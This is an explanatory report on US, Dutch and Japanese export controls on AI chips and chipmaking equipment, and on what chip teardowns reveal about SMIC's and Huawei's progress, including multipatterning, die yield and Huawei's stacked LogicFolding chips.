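# China's domestic AI chips and the power of US-allied compute chokepoints

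## Background: the controls, the chip supply chain and what a chokepoint gives its holder

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced artificial-intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. The Netherlands and Japan have also restricted chipmaking machines. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly huge numbers of multiplications and additions. Developers call the processing power of these chips *compute*, and they need it both to train a model and to run it each time someone uses it. Chinese companies still obtain foreign compute by several routes, legal and illegal. Huawei and other Chinese firms, with heavy state support, have also set out to build a domestic supply.

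The restrictions can be effective because only a few companies can do certain steps in the chip supply chain. Such a step is a chokepoint when it has so few suppliers that they, or their governments, can cut others off.

### From design to server

Nvidia, the Californian company whose graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the world's AI work, designs chips but owns no chip factory. AMD also designs chips without owning factories, and Google designs accelerators for its own data centres. China's main AI chip designer is Huawei, with its Ascend line, followed by Cambricon and several smaller companies. A designer also has to supply the software developers use to program its chips, such as Nvidia's CUDA or Huawei's CANN. Programmers have been writing for CUDA since 2007, which gives Nvidia an advantage that doesn't depend on export rules.

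Engineers lay out a chip's billions of transistors with electronic design automation software, which also simulates the circuit and checks that a given factory can print it. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, dominate this market with Siemens EDA, an American business with a German owner. Empyrean, in Beijing, is the best-known Chinese supplier, but its tools cover less of the work on the most advanced chips than theirs do.

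The finished layout goes onto a set of masks, which work like stencils. A lithography machine uses ultraviolet light to project a mask's pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Other machines then etch away or deposit material according to that pattern, and the cycle repeats for dozens of layers. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, while the newer extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells EUV machines and has never sold one to China. It also leads the DUV market, ahead of Nikon of Japan. A factory without EUV can print finer lines with DUV machines by multipatterning, or printing one layer in several passes, but each extra pass takes time and adds a chance of misalignment. China's lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics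 Equipment, has built its business on older generations of DUV. Chinese toolmakers are stronger in etching and deposition, where Naura and AMEC compete with Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all the leading AI chips, with Samsung a distant rival, and SMIC is China's counterpart. Foundries sell their technology in generations called process nodes. A smaller number of nanometres in a node's name means denser transistors, although the number no longer measures any length on the chip. Nvidia's H100 of 2022, the chip that analysts most often use as a yardstick, is a single die (one piece of silicon) of about 800 square millimetres, close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Defects ruin a larger share of large dies than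 of small ones. The share of dies that work is called the yield, and a foundry with poor yield may run its machines at full speed and still ship few good chips.

An accelerator spends much of its time waiting for data, so manufacturers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. HBM is a stack of thin DRAM dies wired together vertically. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all of it. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is the main Chinese candidate to replace these suppliers. Yield matters more for HBM than for single dies, because one bad die can spoil a whole stack.

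Packaging joins processor and memory on a shared base with very dense wiring. TSMC also dominates this step, and outsourced semiconductor assembly and test firms (OSATs), such as Taiwan's ASE and the American firm Amkor, do part of the work. The largest Chinese OSATs are JCET and Tongfu Microelectronics. One packaged chip may hold several dies, so a designer whose foundry is behind can use more silicon area to make up for some of the lost transistor density.

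The last step is assembling the accelerators into servers, usually eight to a server or, in newer systems, several dozen in a rack that works as one machine. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta build most of the servers that carry Nvidia's chips. China is not dependent in the same way at this step, because Inspur is one of the world's large server makers and Huawei links its own Ascend chips with its own networking equipment.

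China therefore has a company at every step of the chip supply chain, but that alone does not mean the chain works. An Ascend chip needs good lithography, good yield and good memory at the same time, so the scarcest of them limits output.

### How the rules count processing power

American rules rate a chip by its *total processing performance* (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. The official formula is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and the formula doubles it because each step contains two operations.

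An H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is about 2,000 × 8 = 16,000. It runs half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same.

Analysts who add up unlike chips often use a second unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses on-paper processing power as a number of H100s. Huawei rates its Ascend 950 at 1 PFLOPS with 8-bit numbers. The conversion runs:

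- Ascend 950: 1,000 × 8 = 8,000 TPP
- H100: 2,000 × 8 = 16,000 TPP
- 8,000 ÷ 16,000 = 0.5 H100e

A hundred thousand Ascend 950s would thus count as 50,000 H100e. Such sums most easily go wrong when they ignore bit length. Huawei also advertises the same chip at 2 PFLOPS with 4-bit numbers, and comparing that with the H100's 8-bit figure would make the two chips look equal. Multiplying by the bit length (2,000 × 4 = 8,000) corrects this.

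Neither unit measures memory, the links between chips, software or reliability. Nvidia's H20, which the company cut down for the Chinese market, counts as only about 0.15 H100e, yet it reads from its memory faster than an H100 does. When running a finished model, the processor often waits on memory, so the H20 is a good deal more useful for this work than its 0.15 rating suggests. H100e totals are best read as the size of a chip stock on paper, and are a poor guide to what its owner can do with it.

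### The American rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes US export controls. It usually restricts a sale by requiring a licence rather than forbidding it outright, and it announces how officials will treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial" an exporter should expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case review" approval is possible.

Two legal devices extend these rules beyond the United States. Under the *foreign direct product rule*, BIS claims authority over certain goods made abroad if American technology, software or equipment went into making them. Since advanced chip factories everywhere use American tools, the rule can cover a chip that a Taiwanese foundry makes for a customer in a third country. Under the other device, a headquarters test, an exporter needs a licence to send an advanced chip to any company with its headquarters or ultimate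 parent in Macau or in "Country Group D:5" (the countries under an American arms embargo, including China), even if the subsidiary receiving the chip is located elsewhere. BIS has applied this test since November 2023 and confirmed it in guidance of 31 May 2026, which Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) summarises.

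The sequence of controls starts with a rule of 7 October 2022. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the controls on chips, and BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised those on equipment. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) then extended the controls to memory. In 2025 the government reversed course twice, with BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) and BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). Of the two main rules of 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls and BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightened them.

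| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS forbids unlicensed sales to China of advanced AI chips, of computers that contain them, and of certain equipment for making advanced chips. |
| 17 October 2023 (in force 17 November) | BIS forbids unlicensed sales of more types of equipment, and of more chips, including to Chinese-owned companies abroad. |
| 2 December 2024 | BIS forbids unlicensed sales of high-bandwidth memory and further equipment, some of it made outside the United States. |
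| 13 May 2025 | Reversal: BIS drops the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. |
| 10 November 2025 | Reversal: BIS suspends for a year a ban on unlicensed sales to affiliates of blacklisted companies. |
| 15 January 2026 | Loosening: BIS opens case-by-case review for H200-class chips going to China; faster chips still face a presumption of denial. |
| 16 November 2026 (in force 19 November) | BIS forbids unlicensed supply of advanced chips to data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of compute to Chinese-headquartered firms, and unlicensed chip sales to five more countries. |

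BIS has said the first two rounds aimed to limit both China's purchases of advanced chips and its ability to make them. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower links. BIS closed this gap in the 2023 round by dropping the link-speed condition. It now controls any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, along with weaker chips that have high performance for their die size. An Ascend 950, with a TPP of 8,000, would be well inside the controlled range if it were an American product.

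BIS also used its Entity List, which names organisations that suppliers need a licence to serve. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* records that in October 2023 BIS added 13 entities, made up of two Chinese AI chip developers and their subsidiaries, and that foundries need a licence before sending them chips. Such a listing cuts off a designer that owns no factory from the foundries that would make its chips.

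The December 2024 rule moved the controls upstream, to the parts and tools China would use to build its own accelerators. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes eight new and eight revised entries on the American control list, covering memory, equipment, and related software and technology.

In 2025 the US government alternately tightened and loosened the controls. It published the AI Diffusion Rule in January, under President Biden, and dropped it two days before companies would have had to comply. Nvidia disclosed in April that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, and in July that officials had promised to grant one. In September the government issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries of companies on the list, but it later suspended the rule.

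The January 2026 rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and BIS names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the supplier has shipped to American users of the same product. The exporter must certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones or divert foundry capacity from them, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips before export. Nvidia sold chips under this policy for a time, but by November 2026 it was "no longer shipping" them, its interim chief executive said in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia 'no longer' shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China*.

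#### The rule on foreign data centres

All these measures governed the movement of goods. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still rent one in Malaysia and use it over the internet, a practice known as remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that selling computing capacity fell outside the rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips as a result.

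The November 2026 rule ends that arrangement on paper. Anyone who knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre needs a licence if the data centre, wherever it is, gives Chinese-headquartered firms access to more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to 750 H100s at 16,000 TPP each. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes two provisions that make the threshold harder to avoid. Operators must add together data centres that share workloads, and the requirement can apply to chips already installed if the owner later starts renting them to Chinese customers. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule was published have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products shown in an online shop or the posts in a feed, is exempt.

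BIS now also requires a licence for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a raised risk that they will end up elsewhere. Sales to American-headquartered buyers are exempt if the exporter reports them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved entities. The rule also requires foundries and packagers to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS has removed some of the ways to show this when the designer is Chinese. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the data-centre rule does not cover the high-bandwidth memory category.

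The rule's legal basis is less secure than the text implies. BIS maintains that its 2023 rule already barred supplying chips abroad in order to serve Chinese firms remotely, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which fits poorly with the view that it already had that authority. In its announcement, BIS (2026) also credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government. The rule is interim and open for comment until 19 January 2027, and its effect will depend on enforcement.

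### The Dutch and Japanese rules

The Netherlands has withheld permission to export EUV machines to China since 2019. Since September 2023 it has also required licences for ASML's more advanced DUV machines, and it added more machines to the list a year later. Japan has required licences since July 2023 for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, including tools for lithography, etching, deposition and cleaning, unless they go to one of its trusted trading partners. Neither country's list exactly matches the American one, and the sponsors of the proposed MATCH Act in the US Congress want the allies to align their controls with the American ones.

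### Denial, leverage and visibility

A government that controls a chokepoint can do more with it than refuse to sell.

**Denial** means holding a rival back, and the clearest example is keeping EUV machines out of China. Denial comes in degrees. SMIC can push DUV machines further by multipatterning, so the ban raises its costs, delays it and lowers its yields. The size of these effects has to be measured, and it changes as Chinese engineers learn.

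**Leverage** means bargaining with the threat of a cut-off. For example, Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule, and in return Beijing paused its curbs on exporting rare earth minerals, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) has since extended the suspension into January 2027. The threat has value only while there is something left to withhold or restore, so a government that has already denied everything has little to bargain with.

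China also has chokepoints. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US Geological Survey estimates that China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in semiconductors. Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024 in retaliation for American chip controls. It suspended the ban in November 2025 for about a year, and has since extended the suspension by two months, to 27 January 2027.

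**Visibility** means knowing who has the goods. Exporters who use the November exemption for American-headquartered buyers in the five countries must report every month the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Applicants under the January rule must list the remote users in China and seven other places. These records help catch smugglers, and they also matter to people concerned about dangerous AI, whoever builds it. Many proposals for overseeing AI use a training-compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a developer would have to report a training run, admit inspectors or stop. Inspectors cannot apply such a threshold unless they know where the large collections of chips are.

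The three can conflict. A refused customer may turn to a smuggler or to Huawei, and either way the seller no longer knows what the customer has. If enough Chinese customers and suppliers did the same, the world's compute would split into two independent supply chains, which is called bifurcation.

Would such a split weaken the power of the governments that hold today's chokepoints, or concentrate it in the steps that China still cannot do for itself? Could anyone still oversee the development of dangerous AI if half of the chips came from a supply chain that the other side could neither cut off nor monitor?

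## Physical evidence: what taken-apart chips reveal about Chinese manufacturing

SMIC has published no roadmap for its most advanced processes, and Huawei seldom says which factory made a chip. Outsiders therefore learn much of what they know about Chinese chipmaking by buying finished products and taking them apart. An analyst strips away the package, photographs the die, and cuts slices so thin that an electron beam can pass through them. The die's markings and layout help identify the manufacturer, and the spacing of its transistors and wires helps identify the process. TechInsights, a company in Ottawa, has done this work for decades and sells its full results to subscribers. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, published the first report from its own laboratory in June 2026. Enthusiasts also post photographs of dies online.

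### Teardowns from 2023 to 2026

TSMC made Huawei's chips until 2020, and Huawei was the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process, according to the SemiAnalysis report *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). American rules ended this business late that year, and Huawei had to buy Qualcomm processors without 5G for its best phones. Meanwhile, SMIC worked on "7 nm class" processes, which are roughly as dense as TSMC's 7 nm process, and called the successive versions N+1, N+2 and N+3. SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that SMIC was shipping N+1 chips.

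In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro phone without saying who had made its processor, the Kirin 9000S. TechInsights took one apart and concluded that SMIC had made the processor with its N+2 process. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China ten months earlier, and the finding was an early sign that SMIC could make 7 nm-class chips without EUV machines. Huawei's next two phone processors, the Kirin 9010 and 9020, were made with the same process.

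AI chips were harder to trace. An enthusiast who posts as Kurnalsalts photographed the dies of the original Ascend 910, which TSMC made, and its successor, the Ascend 910B. Tom's Hardware reported that the 910B had fewer cores and a substantially different design, and attributed it to SMIC, although photographs like these cannot prove who made a chip. In October 2024, Reuters reported that TechInsights had found a TSMC die inside a 910B. By then, American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei for four years. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing power, Huawei had used an intermediary called Sophgo, through which it bought roughly $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers in 2024.

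The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, also had foreign parts. TechInsights opened several samples and found dies made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’* identifies the memory as HBM2E, an older generation. These samples therefore show less about what SMIC could make than about how much Huawei had bought before the controls on memory took effect and how badly the ban on foundry services had leaked.

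The phone chips, by contrast, show steady progress at SMIC. When Huawei launched the Kirin 9030 late in 2025, observers disagreed about whether SMIC had made it with an improved N+2 process or something closer to 5 nm. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) measured the chip and identified it as the first known to use N+3, a denser version of SMIC's 7 nm-class process. TechInsights judged N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

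SemiAnalysis later published the measurements that TechInsights reserves for subscribers. Ahmad and Wagner compared the Kirin 9030 Pro with MediaTek's Helio G99, a processor for cheap phones that TSMC makes on its N6 process. The comparison is a rough test of the export controls, because the two processes are similar but TSMC could buy the best equipment. The Kirin's N+3 process fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, and N6 fits 107.7 million. They calculated these figures by measuring two common circuits, a small logic gate and a larger storage element, and weighting their densities 60 to 40.

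SMIC has thus slightly passed a process that TSMC introduced around 2020, without the EUV machines that TSMC used for it. TSMC's newer N3P process, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips, has about 224 million transistors per square millimetre by Epoch AI's figures, twice as many as N+3.

### How SMIC prints fine lines without EUV

The smallest pattern that a lithography machine can print in a single exposure depends on its light and its lens. Engineers describe a pattern by its pitch, the distance from one line to the same point on the next, and estimate the limit with this formula:

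smallest pitch = 2 × k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor k₁ sums up everything else about the process. It cannot go below 0.25, and a well-run factory gets it down to about 0.28 for DUV. The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35, which they reach by putting a film of water between the lens and the wafer (hence "immersion"). That gives 2 × 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 80 nanometres. An ordinary EUV machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, reaches about 33 nanometres even with a looser k₁ of 0.4.

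The tightest wires in the Kirin 9030 Pro have a pitch of 32.5 nanometres, so an EUV machine could print them in roughly one exposure. SMIC has to get there from 80. It does so with a technique called self-aligned double patterning, which works like this for a set of parallel lines:

1. The lithography machine prints ridges with a pitch of 80 nanometres.
2. Another machine coats the ridges with a thin, even film.
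3. An etching machine removes the film from all the flat surfaces, leaving a thin wall on each side of every ridge.
4. A further etch removes the ridges. Two walls remain for each ridge, so the pitch is now 40 nanometres.
5. A final etch uses the walls as a stencil and cuts their pattern into the layer below.

If the factory treats the walls as a new set of ridges and repeats the cycle, it halves the pitch again, which is called quadruple patterning. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes its transistors' fins (thin upright strips of silicon) by printing a pitch of 128 nanometres and dividing it by four to get 32. SMIC also appears to use quadruple patterning for the lowest layer of wires, and double patterning for the next two layers, which have pitches of 38 and 40 nanometres. They found no need for quadruple patterning in the wires of the TSMC chip, whose tightest layers have a pitch of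 about 40 nanometres. Higher in the Kirin's wiring, several layers have a pitch of 80 to 82 nanometres, about the smallest that a single DUV exposure can print.

This method reduces throughput. Each halving requires more coating, etching and cleaning, and since the method produces only long unbroken lines, the factory needs further exposures to cut them into useful pieces. If a layer needs three exposures instead of one, each lithography machine processes a third as many wafers for that layer. A factory can make up for this with more machines, which is one reason controls on DUV equipment matter even though DUV is an older technology.

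The extra patterning also lowers yield. Each new exposure has to line up with the pattern already on the wafer to within a few nanometres, and a small misalignment can leave two wires touching or a connection missing. Each added step can also introduce a stray particle or an uneven etch. If 40 added steps each spoiled 0.5% of the dies, together they would spoil about 18% (0.995^40 ≈ 0.82). Ahmad and Wagner saw some signs of these difficulties in their cross-sections. The lowest wires in the Kirin alternate between widths of about 21.5 and 24 nanometres, which fits quadruple patterning, and their trenches narrow towards the bottom more than those in the layers above.

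SMIC also saves space by changing the layout of the circuits, an approach called design-technology co-optimisation. Chip designers build logic from standard cells, small blocks of transistors in rows of fixed height, so shorter cells make a denser chip. SMIC uses only two fins per transistor, which makes the cell shorter but the transistor weaker. It puts the contact for each transistor's gate directly above the active part of the transistor, whereas in TSMC's N6 process it sits to one side. Like TSMC, it leaves a single narrow break between neighbouring cells. The cells in the Kirin are 228 nanometres high, against 240 in the TSMC chip.

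The chips are slower and less efficient than their density would suggest. Ahmad and Wagner note that one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core and draws 1 watt, compared with 4.5 for Huawei's. They attribute this partly to Huawei's core designs, which are some years behind, and partly to the manufacturing process. For AI chips, the process matters most, because a data centre that uses more electricity per calculation can do less computing with the same power supply.

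SMIC still has some room to increase transistor density. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 process could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, similar to TSMC's 5 nm process, but only by using quadruple patterning on at least one more wiring layer. They think getting to N+4 would be harder than getting from N+2 to N+3, since SMIC has already made the easier changes. A later N+5 might reach 164 million by moving the power wiring to the back of the chip, which Intel already does. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's throughout the next five years.

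According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is also licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to HLMC, a foundry in the Hua Hong group, because the government told it to. If HLMC could run these processes, a rule that names only SMIC would cover less of China's advanced production.

### Why Huawei shrank its dies

The dies in the Ascend 910C measure about 665 square millimetres each, and the package holds two of them. The Ascend 950 also has two, but they measure only about 400, according to Epoch AI, which thinks the likely reason is yield. A standard formula shows why area matters so much. If defects land on a wafer at random, with D of them per square centimetre on average, the share of dies with no defect is

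Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres. SMIC does not publish its defect density, so take 0.2 per square centimetre as an assumption:

- 665 mm² die: exp(−6.65 × 0.2) = exp(−1.33) ≈ 26%
- 400 mm² die: exp(−4.00 × 0.2) = exp(−0.80) ≈ 45%

Ignoring waste at the edge, a 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 106 of the large dies, of which 28 would work, enough for 14 packages. The same wafer has room for about 177 of the small dies, of which 79 would work, enough for nearly 40 packages. Each small-die package contains 40% less logic silicon, but the wafer would yield 70% more working silicon in total.

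The gain grows as the process gets worse. The table applies the formula to three die sizes, of which the 140-square-millimetre die represents a phone processor such as the Kirin 9030.

| Defects per cm² | 140 mm² (phone) | 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 665 mm² (Ascend 910C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 76% | 45% | 26% |
| 0.26 | 69% | 35% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 14% | 4% |

The 0.26 row comes from an Epoch AI example, which assumes a 70% yield for a 137-square-millimetre Kirin die and calculates that an 800-square-millimetre die would have a yield of only 12%. The formula is a simplification, because defects cluster and designers often include spare cores so that a die with a faulty core is still usable. But the formula explains how a foundry can make phone chips in quantity and still struggle to make AI chips on the same process.

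A denser process would also have let Huawei shrink the Ascend dies, but not by the 40% observed. By Ahmad and Wagner's measurements, a logic cell on N+3 takes up about 18% less area than one on N+2.

It is unsettled whether the Ascend 950 is made on N+3. Epoch AI says it is. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that the process is too new, and DUV too limiting, to give a viable yield on data-centre-sized dies, and suggests that China might continue with it out of national pride despite commercial failure. Much of the disagreement may be about what counts as a viable yield. A yield of 35% would drive away most of TSMC's customers, but Huawei has no better foundry to go to, and a 400-square-millimetre die is much easier to make than the roughly 800-square-millimetre dies that Nvidia uses. No laboratory appears to have published a teardown of the 950 that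 would show who made it.

The evidence published so far is less direct. In October 2026, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel 2026) benchmarked the 950PR, the version Huawei sells for the first stage of answering a query, but benchmarks measure speed and cannot identify a foundry. Epoch AI also examined a picture that is supposed to show the inside of a 950PR. The memory modules seem to sit too far from the processor to be HBM, which suggests a slower, cheaper kind of memory, similar to what phones and laptops use. Huawei markets this memory as its own HBM. A cross-section of the chip would show which kind it is.

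### Machines and design software

Huawei says its newest phone processor contains no American components (Amir 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*). It also declared its phones free of American parts in 2019, when TSMC was still using American equipment to make their processors. A chip without American components can still be made with foreign equipment.

China's own lithography machines are the weakest part of the chain. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion DUV machine from a Shanghai company, Yuliangsheng. Volume production is much harder than testing, because the machine has to align thousands of wafers a day with the same accuracy. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine that produced EUV light but had not yet made a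 working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI expects no useful result from China's efforts until after 2030. Besides the light source, the hard parts of an EUV machine include making extremely smooth mirrors and keeping the machine running for months with few interruptions.

Chinese companies are much better placed in packaging. Firms such as JCET and Tongfu have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. The Chinese memory maker YMTC already mass-produces chips using hybrid bonding, which joins two pieces of silicon by pressing their copper pads together. China can still buy most of the foreign equipment it needs for this work. According to Epoch AI, export controls don't cover the machines that align and bond whole wafers, sold by EV Group of Austria, or those that place single dies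 on a wafer, sold by Besi of the Netherlands. The controls do cover the deposition tools that fill the vertical copper connections through a die, and some of the etching tools that make the holes for them. Chinese buyers seem to be taking the opportunity. They accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first six months of that year. Naura announced a Chinese-made hybrid bonder in March 2026.

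Restrictions on design software have held Huawei back less than one might expect. Ahmad and Wagner say that Huawei designed the Kirin 9000S and its successors with domestic tools while cut off from Western ones. In 2025 the US government extended its restrictions on this software to other Chinese companies, but it dropped the extension in less than two months as part of a trade deal over rare earths. Huawei, which is on the Entity List, still has no access to the Western tools. Its chips show some effects of this isolation. TSMC offers customers on N6 one set of standard cells for density and another for speed, and designers mix the two on a chip. Ahmad and Wagner found only one set in the Kirin 9030, and they suspect this is because SMIC has few customers and Chinese design software is limited.

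### LogicFolding

In 2026 Huawei presented LogicFolding, its method for raising density without printing finer lines. It splits a processor across two dies and bonds them face to face. In an ordinary chip, a signal may have to travel along several millimetres of wire, with amplifying circuits called buffers along the way to keep it moving. If the two ends of the path sit one above the other, the signal can take a short vertical connection instead. The chip then needs fewer buffers and less power, and it can run faster if that path was the slowest one on the chip.

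TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* describes Huawei's plan to go a step beyond what competitors sell. AMD already stacks memory on top of its processors, while Huawei wants to divide the logic itself across stacked layers. This requires a very dense bond. The solder bumps that join the layers in HBM are too large and too far apart, so Huawei relies on hybrid bonding.

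The Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei launched in September 2026, is the first product to use the technique. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes photographs by Kurnal Insights that show two stacked dies of the same size, about 121 square millimetres each. Geekerwan, a technology channel, had a laboratory cut the chip open and reconstructed it in three dimensions. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports that copper-to-copper bonds join the dies and that about 80,000 vertical connections carry power and signals up through the lower one. The clearance needed around these connections takes up about 8% of the lower die. Geekerwan believes that the upper die comes from N+3 and the lower from N+2, but neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this.

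The two accounts differ on how far Huawei has folded the logic. IT之家 describes one die for logic and another for memory, which would make the chip similar to AMD's. Bùi reports that every major block spans both dies. But in the fastest core, most of the units that do calculations are on the upper die, and the caches (small, fast stores of data) are on the lower one. So far, then, the blocks span both dies mostly by putting their memory under their logic. Epoch AI's timeline also lists the chip as a partial fold.

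Huawei gives the Kirin 9050 Pro's density as 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million in the Kirin 9030 Pro, according to *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip, boosting flagship mobile phone performance* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. These figures are not directly comparable with a foundry's. For the new chip, Huawei counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. That works out to an average of 119 million per layer, less than the 155 million Huawei claims for the older, single-layer chip. Huawei also seems to count transistors more generously than Ahmad and Wagner, who measured 113 million for the process behind the older chip.

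| Process or chip | Million transistors per mm² | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | Ahmad and Wagner measured a chip on sale |
| SMIC N+4 | 138 | Ahmad and Wagner estimated it; no known product |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | Epoch AI, one layer |
| Kirin 9030 Pro | 155 | Huawei's count, one layer, on sale |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | 238 | Huawei's count, two layers, on sale |
| Kirin planned for 2031 | 400 | Huawei's target, number of layers not stated |

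Huawei also reports that the new chip's fastest cores use 41% less power than its predecessor's at the same performance. Global Times (2026) quotes a Huawei executive saying the chip is in mass production. The teardowns support the structure Huawei describes, but the percentages are Huawei's own figures.

Huawei's target for 2031 is 400 million transistors per square millimetre, a density it considers equivalent to a 1.4 nm process. Two layers of today's logic could hold at most about 310 million by Huawei's count, according to Epoch AI, so the target would require more layers, denser layers, or both. Ahmad and Wagner convert the target to their own measure and get 295 million. They get 460 million when they apply Huawei's counting method to an AMD accelerator due in 2026, which also has stacked dies.

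For AI, the more important date is 2030, when Huawei plans to release its first Ascend with LogicFolding. Heat is harder to manage in a stacked AI accelerator than in a stacked phone processor, because the accelerator uses hundreds of watts rather than about 10, and heat from one layer has to escape through the other. A high yield is also much harder to achieve. The factory bonds whole wafers before cutting them, so it cannot choose only the good dies, and both dies in a stack have to work. In Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacks made of phone dies would work (0.70 × 0.70), but only 1 or 2% of those made of 800-square-millimetre dies (0.12 × 0.12). Nvidia expects to sell stacked chips on a 1.6 nm-class process from 2028.

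Huawei's next memory is also only at the announcement stage. According to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, the programme of a 2027 conference lists a Huawei design for high-bandwidth memory made of bonded wafers, with a data connection twice as wide as in HBM4, the latest standard. Huawei plans to pair its own memory with the Ascend 960, due in early 2027. The programme is the only source of technical detail so far, and according to the article, the bonding could lower yields and raise costs.

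### The limits of taking chips apart

A teardown is good evidence of where a part came from and how the factory made it, but only for the sample examined. SemiAnalysis bought several of Huawei's top phones with the Kirin 9030 and found Samsung memory in some and CXMT memory in others, even within the same model. A laboratory that opened just one phone could have concluded either that Huawei still depended on Korean memory or that it had replaced it. Similarly, TechInsights found TSMC dies in every Ascend 910C sample it described, but this doesn't show what share of all 910Cs contain them.

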